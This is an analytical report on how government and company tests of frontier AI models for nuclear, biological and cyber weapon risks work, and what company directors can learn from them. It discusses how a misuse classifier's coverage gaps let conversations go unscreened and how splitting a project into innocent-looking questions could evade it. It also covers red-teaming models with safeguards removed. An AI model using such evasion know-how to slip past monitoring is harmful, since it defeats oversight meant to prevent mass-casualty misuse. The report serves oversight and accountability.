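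The episode also shows that the false-positive rate can change. News about a nuclear crisis can multiply harmless conversations about weapons within days, while the number of people trying to build a weapon stays much the same. The extra review helps, but it could dismiss a real case as harmless. Anthropic publishes neither a combined error rate for the classifier and the review nor a count of the false alarms.

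As evidence that the classifier catches real problems, Anthropic reports that it flagged queries from the company's own red-teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers were not writing prompts for this classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many of their queries the classifier missed. A tester who writes an obviously alarming prompt is also easier to catch than someone who hides their purpose, for example by spreading a project over many innocent-looking questions. Anthropic does not mention catching an actual attempt at misuse.

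Anthropic has not disclosed what share of traffic the classifier covers, though that share matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier examined a random tenth of conversations, it would catch a given concerning conversation less than 10 per cent of the time, despite its 94.8 per cent detection rate in the test. Gaps in coverage can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, based on a report Anthropic published in August 2026, described a gap that had lasted eleven months.

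### What the classifier cannot tell an overseer

The test figures measure how well a filter sorts prompts. They would be the same whether Claude knew nothing about weapon design or could correct a weapon designer's mistakes. Anthropic could replace Claude with a far more capable model, run the same prompts through the same classifier, and again report 94.8 per cent, so a director could not use the figure to judge whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one.

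The NNSA shared a list of indicators for recognizing worrying questions, but not the answers that anyone would need to grade a model. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the general problem that companies without realistic information about threats struggle to design tests and to decide what level of risk should concern them. The list solves only the monitoring part of this problem.

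A high score also cannot show that the NNSA's list of indicators is complete. Anthropic built the classifier from that list and generated the test prompts from the NNSA's examples. If the agency left a dangerous subject out of both because even naming it would reveal too much, the classifier would not look for it, the test would not include it, and the detection rate would still be 94.8 per cent. Some NNSA staff presumably know what the agency withheld, and they could tell Anthropic that the list has gaps without describing them. Whether they have done so is unknown, but management could ask the agency, and the answer might well be unclassified.

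Another possible gap, unrelated to secrecy, concerns how groups obtain nuclear material. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, argue that getting this material is the main obstacle to a bomb for terrorists and other non-state groups. They think such a group could possibly build a crude device from public information. Their paper grew out of workshops that the Frontier Model Forum funded for AI developers and nuclear security experts. The workshops focused on theft and sabotage at nuclear facilities, partly because work on weapons requires highly classified information.

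If Case Lackner and Kara are right, some dangerous conversations would hardly mention weapons. A user might ask a model to combine a plant's licence applications, environmental reports and satellite images to work out its layout, or to write convincing emails that trick staff into revealing how the plant is guarded. Anthropic says the NNSA's indicators cover nuclear weapons development, but does not say whether they also cover attacks on facilities. Experts at the workshops also noted that many of these risks resemble those facing other infrastructure, so a nuclear filter may not be the best way to catch them.

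### Other developers and later results

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build a similar filter with the NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other company is publicly known to have adopted it. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard, but names no company that uses one. This is weak evidence that no company does, because the Forum releases material on nuclear threats only after expert review, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, and a developer may prefer not to advertise what its filters look for.

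No newer test figures have come to light either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has two sections on chemical and biological weapons, one on sabotage by AI models and one on automated research, but none on nuclear weapons. The company says it concentrates on a few high-priority catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns elsewhere, including through its safeguards team. A director who relies on these reports for a regular account of the company's most serious risks would have to ask separately about the nuclear classifier.

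Anthropic has the indicator list, so it can keep running the classifier without the government's help. It cannot update the list in the same way, because only people with access to the NNSA's classified findings can turn new findings into indicators. Salem reported in March 2026 that the Energy Department was reviewing its dealings with Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the NNSA still does this. If it has stopped, the classifier still screens for the indicators the NNSA was willing to share in 2025, in conversations with models that are now considerably more capable.

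## OpenAI's nuclear evaluations without classified information

In early 2025, OpenAI tested several models on nuclear and radiological weapons using only unclassified questions and published the scores. Its directors can read these results without a clearance, whereas Anthropic's directors cannot see the NNSA's detailed findings. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every step towards a weapon. In April 2025, it dropped nuclear risk from the categories it must measure before major releases, partly because much of the subject is secret.

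### The two sets of questions

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, *Deep research system card* and *GPT-4.5 system card* report results on the same two sets of multiple-choice questions. Jake Hecla, then a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, including reactor physics, enrichment, the detection of nuclear material and some weapon physics. The second has 87 harder questions that require calculation, connections between fields, or tacit knowledge, which people gain more from practice than from reading. OpenAI describes the second set as unclassified but potentially sensitive.

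OpenAI says the harder set covers nine topics, but it lists ten. Most concern radioactive material, including how someone might obtain medical sources or sabotage a facility. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, directly concern nuclear explosives. OpenAI does not say how many questions each topic has, but if each has about the same number, those two make up about 17 of the 87 questions. A model could get all 17 wrong and still score 80 per cent.

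Deep research, a model that searches the web before it answers, did best, scoring 77 per cent on the general set and 74 per cent on the harder one. On the general set, it scored 3 percentage points higher than o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and GPT-4.5 did about as well as o3-mini. On the harder set, o3-mini scored about 10 points below o1, and GPT-4.5 scored 9 points above the older GPT-4o.

These differences are small in absolute terms. A score of 74 per cent on 87 questions means 64 correct answers, and with a different 87 questions of the same difficulty, the score could easily fall between 64 and 82 per cent. The 9-point gain that OpenAI calls a significant improvement is about eight questions. Guessing also raises scores. If each question had four options, a model that knew 57 answers and guessed the other 30 would average about 64 correct answers.

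For one set of biology questions about laboratory know-how, OpenAI reports that deep research with browsing scored 72 per cent, against 80 per cent for the consensus of human experts. The text of the nuclear sections has no such comparison, so a director cannot tell whether 74 per cent is the level of a good student or of an experienced weapons engineer. OpenAI does specify that it tested the version of deep research with safeguards, so a few of the wrong answers may have been refusals. Anthropic does not specify which version of its model it tested in its nuclear passages.

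### Ten experts and 123 conversations

For o3-mini, OpenAI also had ten radiological and nuclear experts talk to a version of the model not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Scale, a company that supplies AI developers with data and specialists, recruited the experts. They learned OpenAI's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), passed a 20-question screening quiz, and then looked for ways the model could help someone make a weapon. Free conversation usefully supplements multiple-choice questions because it can show whether a model corrects a flawed plan or only recognises a right answer.

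The experts rated 61 of the 123 conversations Low, 54 Medium and 8 High. Further expert reviews lowered all eight High ratings to Medium or Low. OpenAI also gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the version with safeguards. It mostly refused, and all its responses were rated Low.

OpenAI does not say why the reviewers lowered the ratings. They may have found errors that the first experts missed. But OpenAI used no classified information, so the reviewers had to judge the answers against public knowledge. A correct detail missing from the open literature could have looked to them like a mistake. A reviewer who knew from a government job that the detail was correct could not lawfully have said so. OpenAI's directors could at least ask for the eight transcripts and the reviewers' notes, and secrecy law is unlikely to prevent this.

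### What the tests leave out

In all three cards, OpenAI states that it used no US classified information or Restricted Data, that this limits its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. It believes none of the three models can meaningfully help develop nuclear or radiological weapons, but adds that this judgement is "limited by what we can test". For o3-mini, the judgement covers only the version with safeguards.

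The warning is accurate, but it matters more for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. A question about stealing a radioactive medical source may need no Restricted Data, so unclassified questions can cover radiological weapons fairly well. Hecla's questions about atomic bombs could not draw on classified designs and production steps.

If their main obstacle is getting nuclear material, as Case Lackner and Kara argue, then questions about theft and sabotage cover much of the danger from terrorists. Those questions are much less useful for judging how much a model could help a state that already has the material but is stuck on a design problem.

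In the two later cards, OpenAI adds that enrichment equipment and fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to conceal. This is a good reason to think that few people could act on a model's advice. It isn't evidence about the quality of the advice, since people would face the same barriers even if the advice included every nuclear secret.

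The nuclear sections also lack the risk level, such as Low or Medium, that OpenAI assigns each model for biology, hacking, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI doesn't say what score on either question set would have worried it, so a director has the percentages but no threshold to compare them with.

### What a director gains from an unclassified test

OpenAI's directors can examine every step of the evaluations, from the questions to the conclusions. Without any agency's permission, they can have an independent nuclear engineer read the questions, ask management to run the same set on each new model, and challenge the conclusion if the scores rise sharply.

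The public is in a weaker position than the directors because OpenAI published the nuclear scores but not the questions. Outsiders have to trust that the questions are good and the answer key is correct. OpenAI says the questions cannot be found online, and it has a good reason to keep them private, since deep research can look up answers. On the public professional-level hacking challenges, the model's success rate fell from 29.6 to 17.7 per cent when OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions on the web.

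The case against relying on such tests is that a score could mislead in either direction. A model that knows the textbooks might score highly yet be of little use to someone with a real engineering problem. Another might do poorly on multiple-choice questions but be very helpful over weeks of planning. Two models with the same score of 74 per cent could differ greatly in how well they help with the secret steps.

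Public and classified scores probably rise together to some extent, because a model that is better at physics and engineering should do better on both. The NNSA could check this by running Hecla's questions and its own on the same models and publishing only how closely the rankings agree. No such comparison is public. Even if the rankings agree closely now, they might diverge once models answer nearly all of the unclassified questions. Comparing models would then require harder questions, and on weapon design those soon involve material that an author without access to secrets cannot write about.

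A company could combine Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's by submitting its models to the NNSA and also publishing its own unclassified results. Its directors could examine only the unclassified test, which is the weaker of the two.

### Nuclear risk in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's policy on the most severe dangers, the Preparedness Framework, determines which risks the company must measure. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons as one category. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, tracks only three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological risk to a new group called Research Categories.

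For a tracked category, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, tests every model the policy covers before deployment, and commits to publishing evaluations for major releases. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. For a research category, the company promises to study the threat, work on better tests and share summaries "where feasible". OpenAI sets no nuclear threshold. If a model could help significantly with a nuclear weapon, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, taking into account the difficulty of handling classified information.

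OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It does not say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails. Its explanation mainly concerns measurability, since it argues that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It also mentions the physical barriers, which bear on plausibility.

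As a result, secrecy weakened OpenAI's obligation to measure the risk, although the company did not claim that the danger had lessened. The decision is still defensible, because a routine score from a test that omits the hardest steps could falsely reassure directors, and OpenAI says it still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons. But refusal tests measure the safeguards, and directors also need to know what the model could reveal if someone got around them.

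OpenAI says it will prioritise nuclear over radiological research because a nuclear attack would be much more severe. This ranks the harms sensibly, but unclassified tests are weakest for nuclear weapons, so progress will depend heavily on the government. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the research categories as an addition. That is fair for most of the list, but nuclear risk was demoted from a tracked category.

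Since April 2025, the framework has not required OpenAI to publish a nuclear score with each model. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The scores from early 2025 do not indicate what Astra knows about nuclear weapons. Two weeks before that announcement, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It is unclear whether the new version will restore nuclear risk to the tracked categories.

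OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It includes nuclear weapons in one of its risk categories and repeats that they cannot be fully studied without classified information. Of the category's three tiers, Tier 2 refers to "known biological or chemical threats", and Tier 3 to new threats comparable to a highly dangerous biological agent. A model that helped a novice design a known type of atomic bomb would not fit Tier 2 as written, and would fit Tier 3 only on a loose reading. A company that read the tiers literally could therefore find that none of them covered a model with serious nuclear abilities.

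### OpenAI's cleared researchers and the national laboratories

By then, OpenAI had made an agreement that could have given it access to the missing expertise. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published on 30 January, that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that work on US nuclear weapons, would share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the purpose was national security research.

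The agreement also covered the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. For this work, OpenAI promised to review individual uses carefully and to have its own "researchers with security clearances" advise on AI safety. It did not disclose how many such researchers it had, what level of clearance they held, or which agency had sponsored them. The level matters because an ordinary Secret clearance would not have covered secret weapons data.

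Reviewing how laboratory scientists use a model is different from testing whether it could help an outsider build a bomb. The researchers might still learn something about that risk, for example if a weapons scientist told them that the model had solved a problem correctly. But they could not lawfully share a classified detail like that with an uncleared director, and they might not learn much from it about how the public version of the model behaves. There is no later public account of what these researchers have done.

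By August 2025 the model was in use. NNSA (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year and was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Both announcements describe scientists using the model to speed up research. Neither is evidence of a nuclear safety test, though the government could presumably have run one on that network.

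In January, OpenAI had hoped that the partnership would lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In December it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department. Its announcement, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), lists an event where more than 1,000 scientists tried AI models on problems from their own fields, as well as the models on Venado. The only safety tests the announcement describes are evaluations of laboratory biology with Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory. It doesn't mention a nuclear risk test or the cleared researchers.

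The government may have evaluated an OpenAI model for nuclear risks in 2026. *Governo Trump pede à OpenAI restrição no lançamento do GPT-5.6* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6 before he discussed its release with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Energy Department could have been among them, but the article does not name it, and the government's main concern was the model's hacking ability. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no nuclear evaluation took place, since the NNSA had been testing Claude for about seven months before the public heard of it.

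## Classified tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from several developers for national security risks, often before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its newest agreements allow tests in classified environments, but CAISI did not say whether any of the completed evaluations took place in such an environment. It also ran a week of biology tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic mentions those tests in the model's system card but does not give the results.

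### Voluntary agreements and a taskforce of agencies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and its British counterpart planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not mention classified testing or publication of the results.

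*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding. The promised feedback was also narrower than a test result, so a company might learn that it should strengthen a filter without learning how well its model had answered the questions that exposed the weakness.

In November 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with 10 of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part, covering nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure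 and conventional military capabilities. The members contribute experts and technical infrastructure, and they develop tests and carry out red-teaming together.

CAISI is a standards agency and probably employs few people who know how a weapons programme works, so it has good reason to borrow experts from other institutions. But shared testing makes it harder to tell who controls a result. If a national laboratory wrote the questions and NSA staff graded the answers, CAISI would probably need the consent of both before telling the developer how its model did. A director of the company who wanted the result might have to persuade an agency that has no agreement with the company.

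### The terms of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI.

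NIST gave neither the date of the renegotiation nor the new wording. If MeriTalk is right, CAISI still treated Anthropic as a partner more than two months after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. But the renegotiation could have happened before the order, so it does not show that CAISI was still testing Claude afterward.

NIST writes that the agreements "support testing in classified environments" but does not report that such a test has happened. NIST could mean the three new agreements or all five, so it is unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted the same term.

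NIST also writes that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. It describes this as common practice, so the agreements may not require it. Refusals are less likely to hide what a model can do when its safeguards are reduced or removed.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. NIST does not say whether that feedback goes to the developers, to CAISI or to both. It lists the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, but does not list informing the public.

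### More than 40 evaluations

If CAISI began counting with the first agreements in August 2024, 40 evaluations by May 2026 is an average of about two a month. NIST does not list the evaluations or say how many have a published result.

The total is also hard to interpret. A week of biology tests and a week of hacking tests on the same model could count as one evaluation or two. NIST gives the total right after describing access under the agreements, so the total may exclude models from Chinese companies, which have no such agreements. Even if someone had found every public report, dividing the number of reports by 40 would therefore give an unreliable estimate of the share of evaluations made public.

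Some of the 40 evaluations covered state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. A developer normally publishes a system card only when it announces a model, so the public may not even know the names of these models. Secrecy rules probably don't stop management from telling the developer's directors which models it has sent to CAISI, though.

### A week of biology tests on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic describes CAISI's biology tests in two sentences of the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026. CAISI and unnamed government partners tested the model over one week to examine how far it could "suggest accurate protocols and propose actionable ideas" for biology experts in a national security context. Anthropic does not report the results.

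This omission stands out because the card lists seven evaluations relevant to Anthropic's threshold for helping a state weapons programme with biology, and reports an outcome for the other six.

| Evaluation | Outcome that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Creative biology trial | People with the model scored about twice as high as those without it |
| Virology protocol trial | 6.6 critical failures on average, against a threshold of 1.8 |
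| Red-teaming by outside experts | Useful for speed and breadth, but not consistently able to produce new insights |
| Red-teaming by CAISI | None |
| Automated creative biology questions | 60 per cent, against 14 per cent for biologists on some of the questions |
| Short computational tasks | Above the lower threshold on all six |
| General computational biology | Above the human expert baseline |

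The virology protocol trial is an example of how much a reader can learn from a published result. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial, in which biologists with doctorates had to write a step-by-step method for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. People using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 of them on average. Fewer failures mean the model gave better help, and Anthropic would have become concerned at an average below 1.8.

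The comparison with earlier models is less clear. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 8.4 failures and people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so Opus 4.6 seems to have helped less than Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4 group had two days, the Opus 4.6 group three and the Opus 4.5 group four. Anthropic notes that some of the difference may come from the schedule, since the groups with more days had fewer failures.

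In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 because it thought the stricter figure better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in a real laboratory.

In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic reports an average of 4.3 failures, which would have crossed the old threshold but is well short of the new one. The new threshold may well be better, and a director can ask the experts why they recommended it. Without a threshold or a score for CAISI's test, nobody outside could notice a similar change there.

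### Why the result may be missing

It is unclear whether CAISI's biology result is classified. The tests focused on national security and involved government partners, so some questions may have drawn on classified knowledge. But in the same card, Anthropic cites secrecy as the reason the NNSA shares so little about its nuclear tests, and it gives no such explanation for CAISI's biology tests. This is weak evidence that secrecy was not the reason in CAISI's case, since Anthropic could have cited it there too.

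CAISI may not have finished its analysis when the card came out, or it may have given Anthropic the result in confidence. The result could also be unclassified but too dangerous to publish. Anthropic has this concern about its own tests. It values the automated creative biology questions partly because they deal with harmless organisms and so produce little dangerous information.

Anthropic also does not say whether it received the result before releasing the model. It based its decision that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold mainly on its trials and expert red-teaming. The red-team findings it summarises when explaining the decision closely match those of its own panel, and it does not cite CAISI there. Anthropic's directors could therefore ask whether management had CAISI's findings when it made the decision.

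Judging by the public record, Anthropic seems to have given the government more information than it got back. It promised CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute a "minimally redacted" copy of its internal report on the model's capabilities. CAISI can compare that report with its own findings, but Anthropic's board can do so only if CAISI has shared those findings with the company.

CAISI also tested the same model's hacking ability over one week, and Anthropic does report an outcome for these tests. The model attempted hundreds of challenges by itself and helped security specialists with real tasks. The tests uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and closed source software, which CAISI was to report to the software's maintainers. Anthropic does not give the number of vulnerabilities or the share of challenges that the model solved, but a director can learn from this passage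 that the model helped find real flaws.

The difference between the two subjects may explain part of this. Once a maintainer has repaired a software flaw, it is largely safe to say that a model found it. A correct step in a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous because nobody can patch it. But this justifies withholding only the details. Anthropic published a general verdict from its own biology experts without revealing any protocol, and CAISI could in principle have supplied a similar one.

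### What Anthropic says it cannot know

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic again acknowledges that restricted access to information limits its understanding of who might build biological weapons. It is also unsure how a model's abilities translate into real danger. It was still substantially uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, and found the case that it was less clear than it would have liked.

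Anthropic does not specify which restrictions it means. Restrictions on intelligence about foreign weapons programmes are an obvious candidate, since such intelligence would show where those programmes are stuck and so what help would benefit them most. Some TRAINS agencies probably have this intelligence, which is a good reason to involve them. A biology test they helped design might measure the danger much more directly than Deloitte's trial.

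The same advantage would make the score harder to use outside the government. Suppose CAISI told Anthropic that the model had solved three of ten problems. The result would be alarming if one of the three was the step that a hostile programme could not manage, but it would matter little if all three were routine. Someone without access to the classified intelligence could not tell which, so an unclassified score would be of limited use to Anthropic's directors unless CAISI also told them how serious the result was.

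### Biology in the later Claude cards

Anthropic's later card for Mythos Preview lists no CAISI test among its biological and chemical evaluations. Neither does the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two versions of the same model. CAISI may have stopped testing Claude on biology, or Anthropic may have stopped mentioning the tests. The president's February order may have caused the change, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

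By June, an independent result would have been more useful. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near its threshold for new biological weapons and could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams. Its strongest piece of evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design protection for crops against an engineered version of the rice blast fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, but two of the three teams without one did better than all three teams with one. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

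Six teams is a small sample, and defending a crop is a different task from building a weapon. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory. The national laboratories in TRAINS may be able to test some of them, and could use examples too dangerous for a company to handle. It is unclear whether these laboratories have examined Mythos 5.

### Which government results become public

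CAISI has published other results in detail. In September 2025, it released a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models were weaker on most tests and much easier to trick into following malicious instructions. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company and owed it no confidentiality. The US government had also instructed CAISI, in the AI Action Plan, to examine Chinese models for censorship and official Chinese positions, and to publish the evaluations where appropriate.

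In November 2024, the US and UK institutes also jointly published their pre-release tests of an American model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including biology scores. The Opus 4.6 tests involved the same developer, the same US agency under a new name, and the same subject, so neither biology as a subject nor an agreement with a developer rules out publication. However, the 2024 biology questions covered ordinary research tasks, while the 2026 tests focused on national security and involved other agencies. Whether results are published may depend more on the questions than on the model. The change of administration and the renegotiated agreements could also have contributed to the difference.

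Some British findings reach the public through the developers. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic gives the UK AI Security Institute separate sections on the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards, its behaviour and how well people can monitor its reasoning. The contents page lists no section for CAISI, although a general heading covers "additional external testers". Anthropic evidently has no general objection to publishing a government's findings, but it could still choose among them, and the public would not see what it left out.

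NIST's announcements contain no rule for when CAISI publishes results. The known cases suggest that a result is more likely to be published when the questions are harmless, when the developer agrees or has no say, and when the government wants people to know. If so, the published results are a poor guide to the unpublished ones. The DeepSeek comparison, for example, shows that American models did better on the tests CAISI chose, but not how dangerous the best American model is in absolute terms.

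CAISI may also have a reason to withhold harmless findings. If it announced every reassuring biology result and withheld the alarming ones, people would soon treat each missing result as a warning, and a hostile group would know which model to try. The agency can avoid this by withholding all results of a certain kind. Under such a policy, the missing result for Opus 4.6 would not indicate whether CAISI found anything dangerous.

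## The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can choose to give the government early access to them. Developers have no right to see the government's assessment, and their boards have no role in the scheme. Officials finished the rules by early August but kept them confidential. At the end of October, they claimed in a lawsuit that every page they had found on the subject was exempt from disclosure.

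### The terms of section 3

The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries 60 days to set up the scheme. The NSA acts for the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for Homeland Security. The secretaries only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

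Their first task, in section 3(a), is to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers can use to compare models. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does not define a covered frontier model either. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, the benchmark could mark a move away from the government's earlier compute thresholds. Those were based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a company can work out in advance, unlike its score on a secret test.

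The threshold itself may not be legally secret, because "classified" describes the benchmarking process. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the lawsuit over the scheme, the advocacy group Protect Democracy argues that only the benchmarking method is meant to be classified. On that reading, officials could describe the threshold publicly in words. Jenner & Block, however, treats the designation as a non-public benchmark.

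The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer only to the choice of threshold, but it probably also covers the decision on each model, since section 3(b) lets developers ask whether a model qualifies and names no one else to answer. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final decision therefore lies with the head of an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

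The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Chambers' *White House Issues New Executive Order as AI Advances Continue* reads this as an option for the agencies, and section 5(c) supports that reading because it rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. If an assessment is classified, the agencies can share it only with employees who have a clearance and a need to know. The order does not prevent the agencies from also writing an unclassified summary.

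Under Section 3(b), the voluntary part, developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help select "trusted partners" that receive the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to these partners. If that release were planned for 1 October, the government could have the model from 1 September, and the general public would get it some time after the partners.

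The order leaves unclear whether the government tests a model before the 30 days begin or uses part of them to run the benchmark. A model is covered only once the NSA Director finds that it meets the threshold, and the Director presumably needs test results to decide that. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, that the order does not define when the period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it runs out. The White House had earlier considered a 90-day period, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

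Under section 3(c), section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licensing or permit system for AI models, so a company can decline to take part without breaking the order. But this limit applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. The Mondaq article suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

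### What reaches a director

If a director learns that the NSA has designated the company's new model, they know that it is above a threshold, but they might not know where the threshold lies or how far above it the model scored. They learn even less if the NSA decides that the model isn't covered, since the threshold could be so high that only a model with extraordinary hacking ability would reach it. The designation also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with a biological or nuclear weapon might still not be covered.

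If management never submits the model, there is no designation. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps in a voluntary scheme, along with narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks. But the company decides whether to submit a model, and directors can demand to know how management made that decision. They can also ask whether the NSA offered an assessment, whether it was classified, and which employees read it. The answers may well be unclassified even if the assessment is classified.

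The scheme's timing is fairly good for a board. The government's review comes before the release to trusted partners, so it should usually be over by the time directors consider a general release. An unclassified summary could reach them in time if an agency wrote one.

The order does not require a company to tell its board about any of this. Under the separate White House accord of September 2026, signatories will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

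### The confidential framework

The administration met its deadline of 1 August. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that only a few people had seen the framework by September, and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that several large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had travelled to Washington on 4 August to review it. She described the document as a draft, so officials may still have been open to changes after the deadline.

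The framework applies to models whose developers keep their code private, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 5 August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending it to open models.

Much of the scheme was operating before the framework existed. Protect Democracy writes that in late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. De Mooy describes a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6 and about 100 organisations with access, none of them chosen by published criteria. She also mentions reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If the reports are correct, directors lost one of the few unclassified sources they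 could have used for comparison soon after the order was signed.

In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the agencies nor the companies had to publish a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". He could have used that word whether the reviewers found nothing new or a serious problem that OpenAI then fixed.

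OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber abilities Critical, so its directors could read the company's own evidence on the risk that the government was testing. The government could help them most by saying whether its testers got the model to do anything that OpenAI's testers had not. A yes or no answer would reveal little about the benchmark.

### Sixty withheld pages

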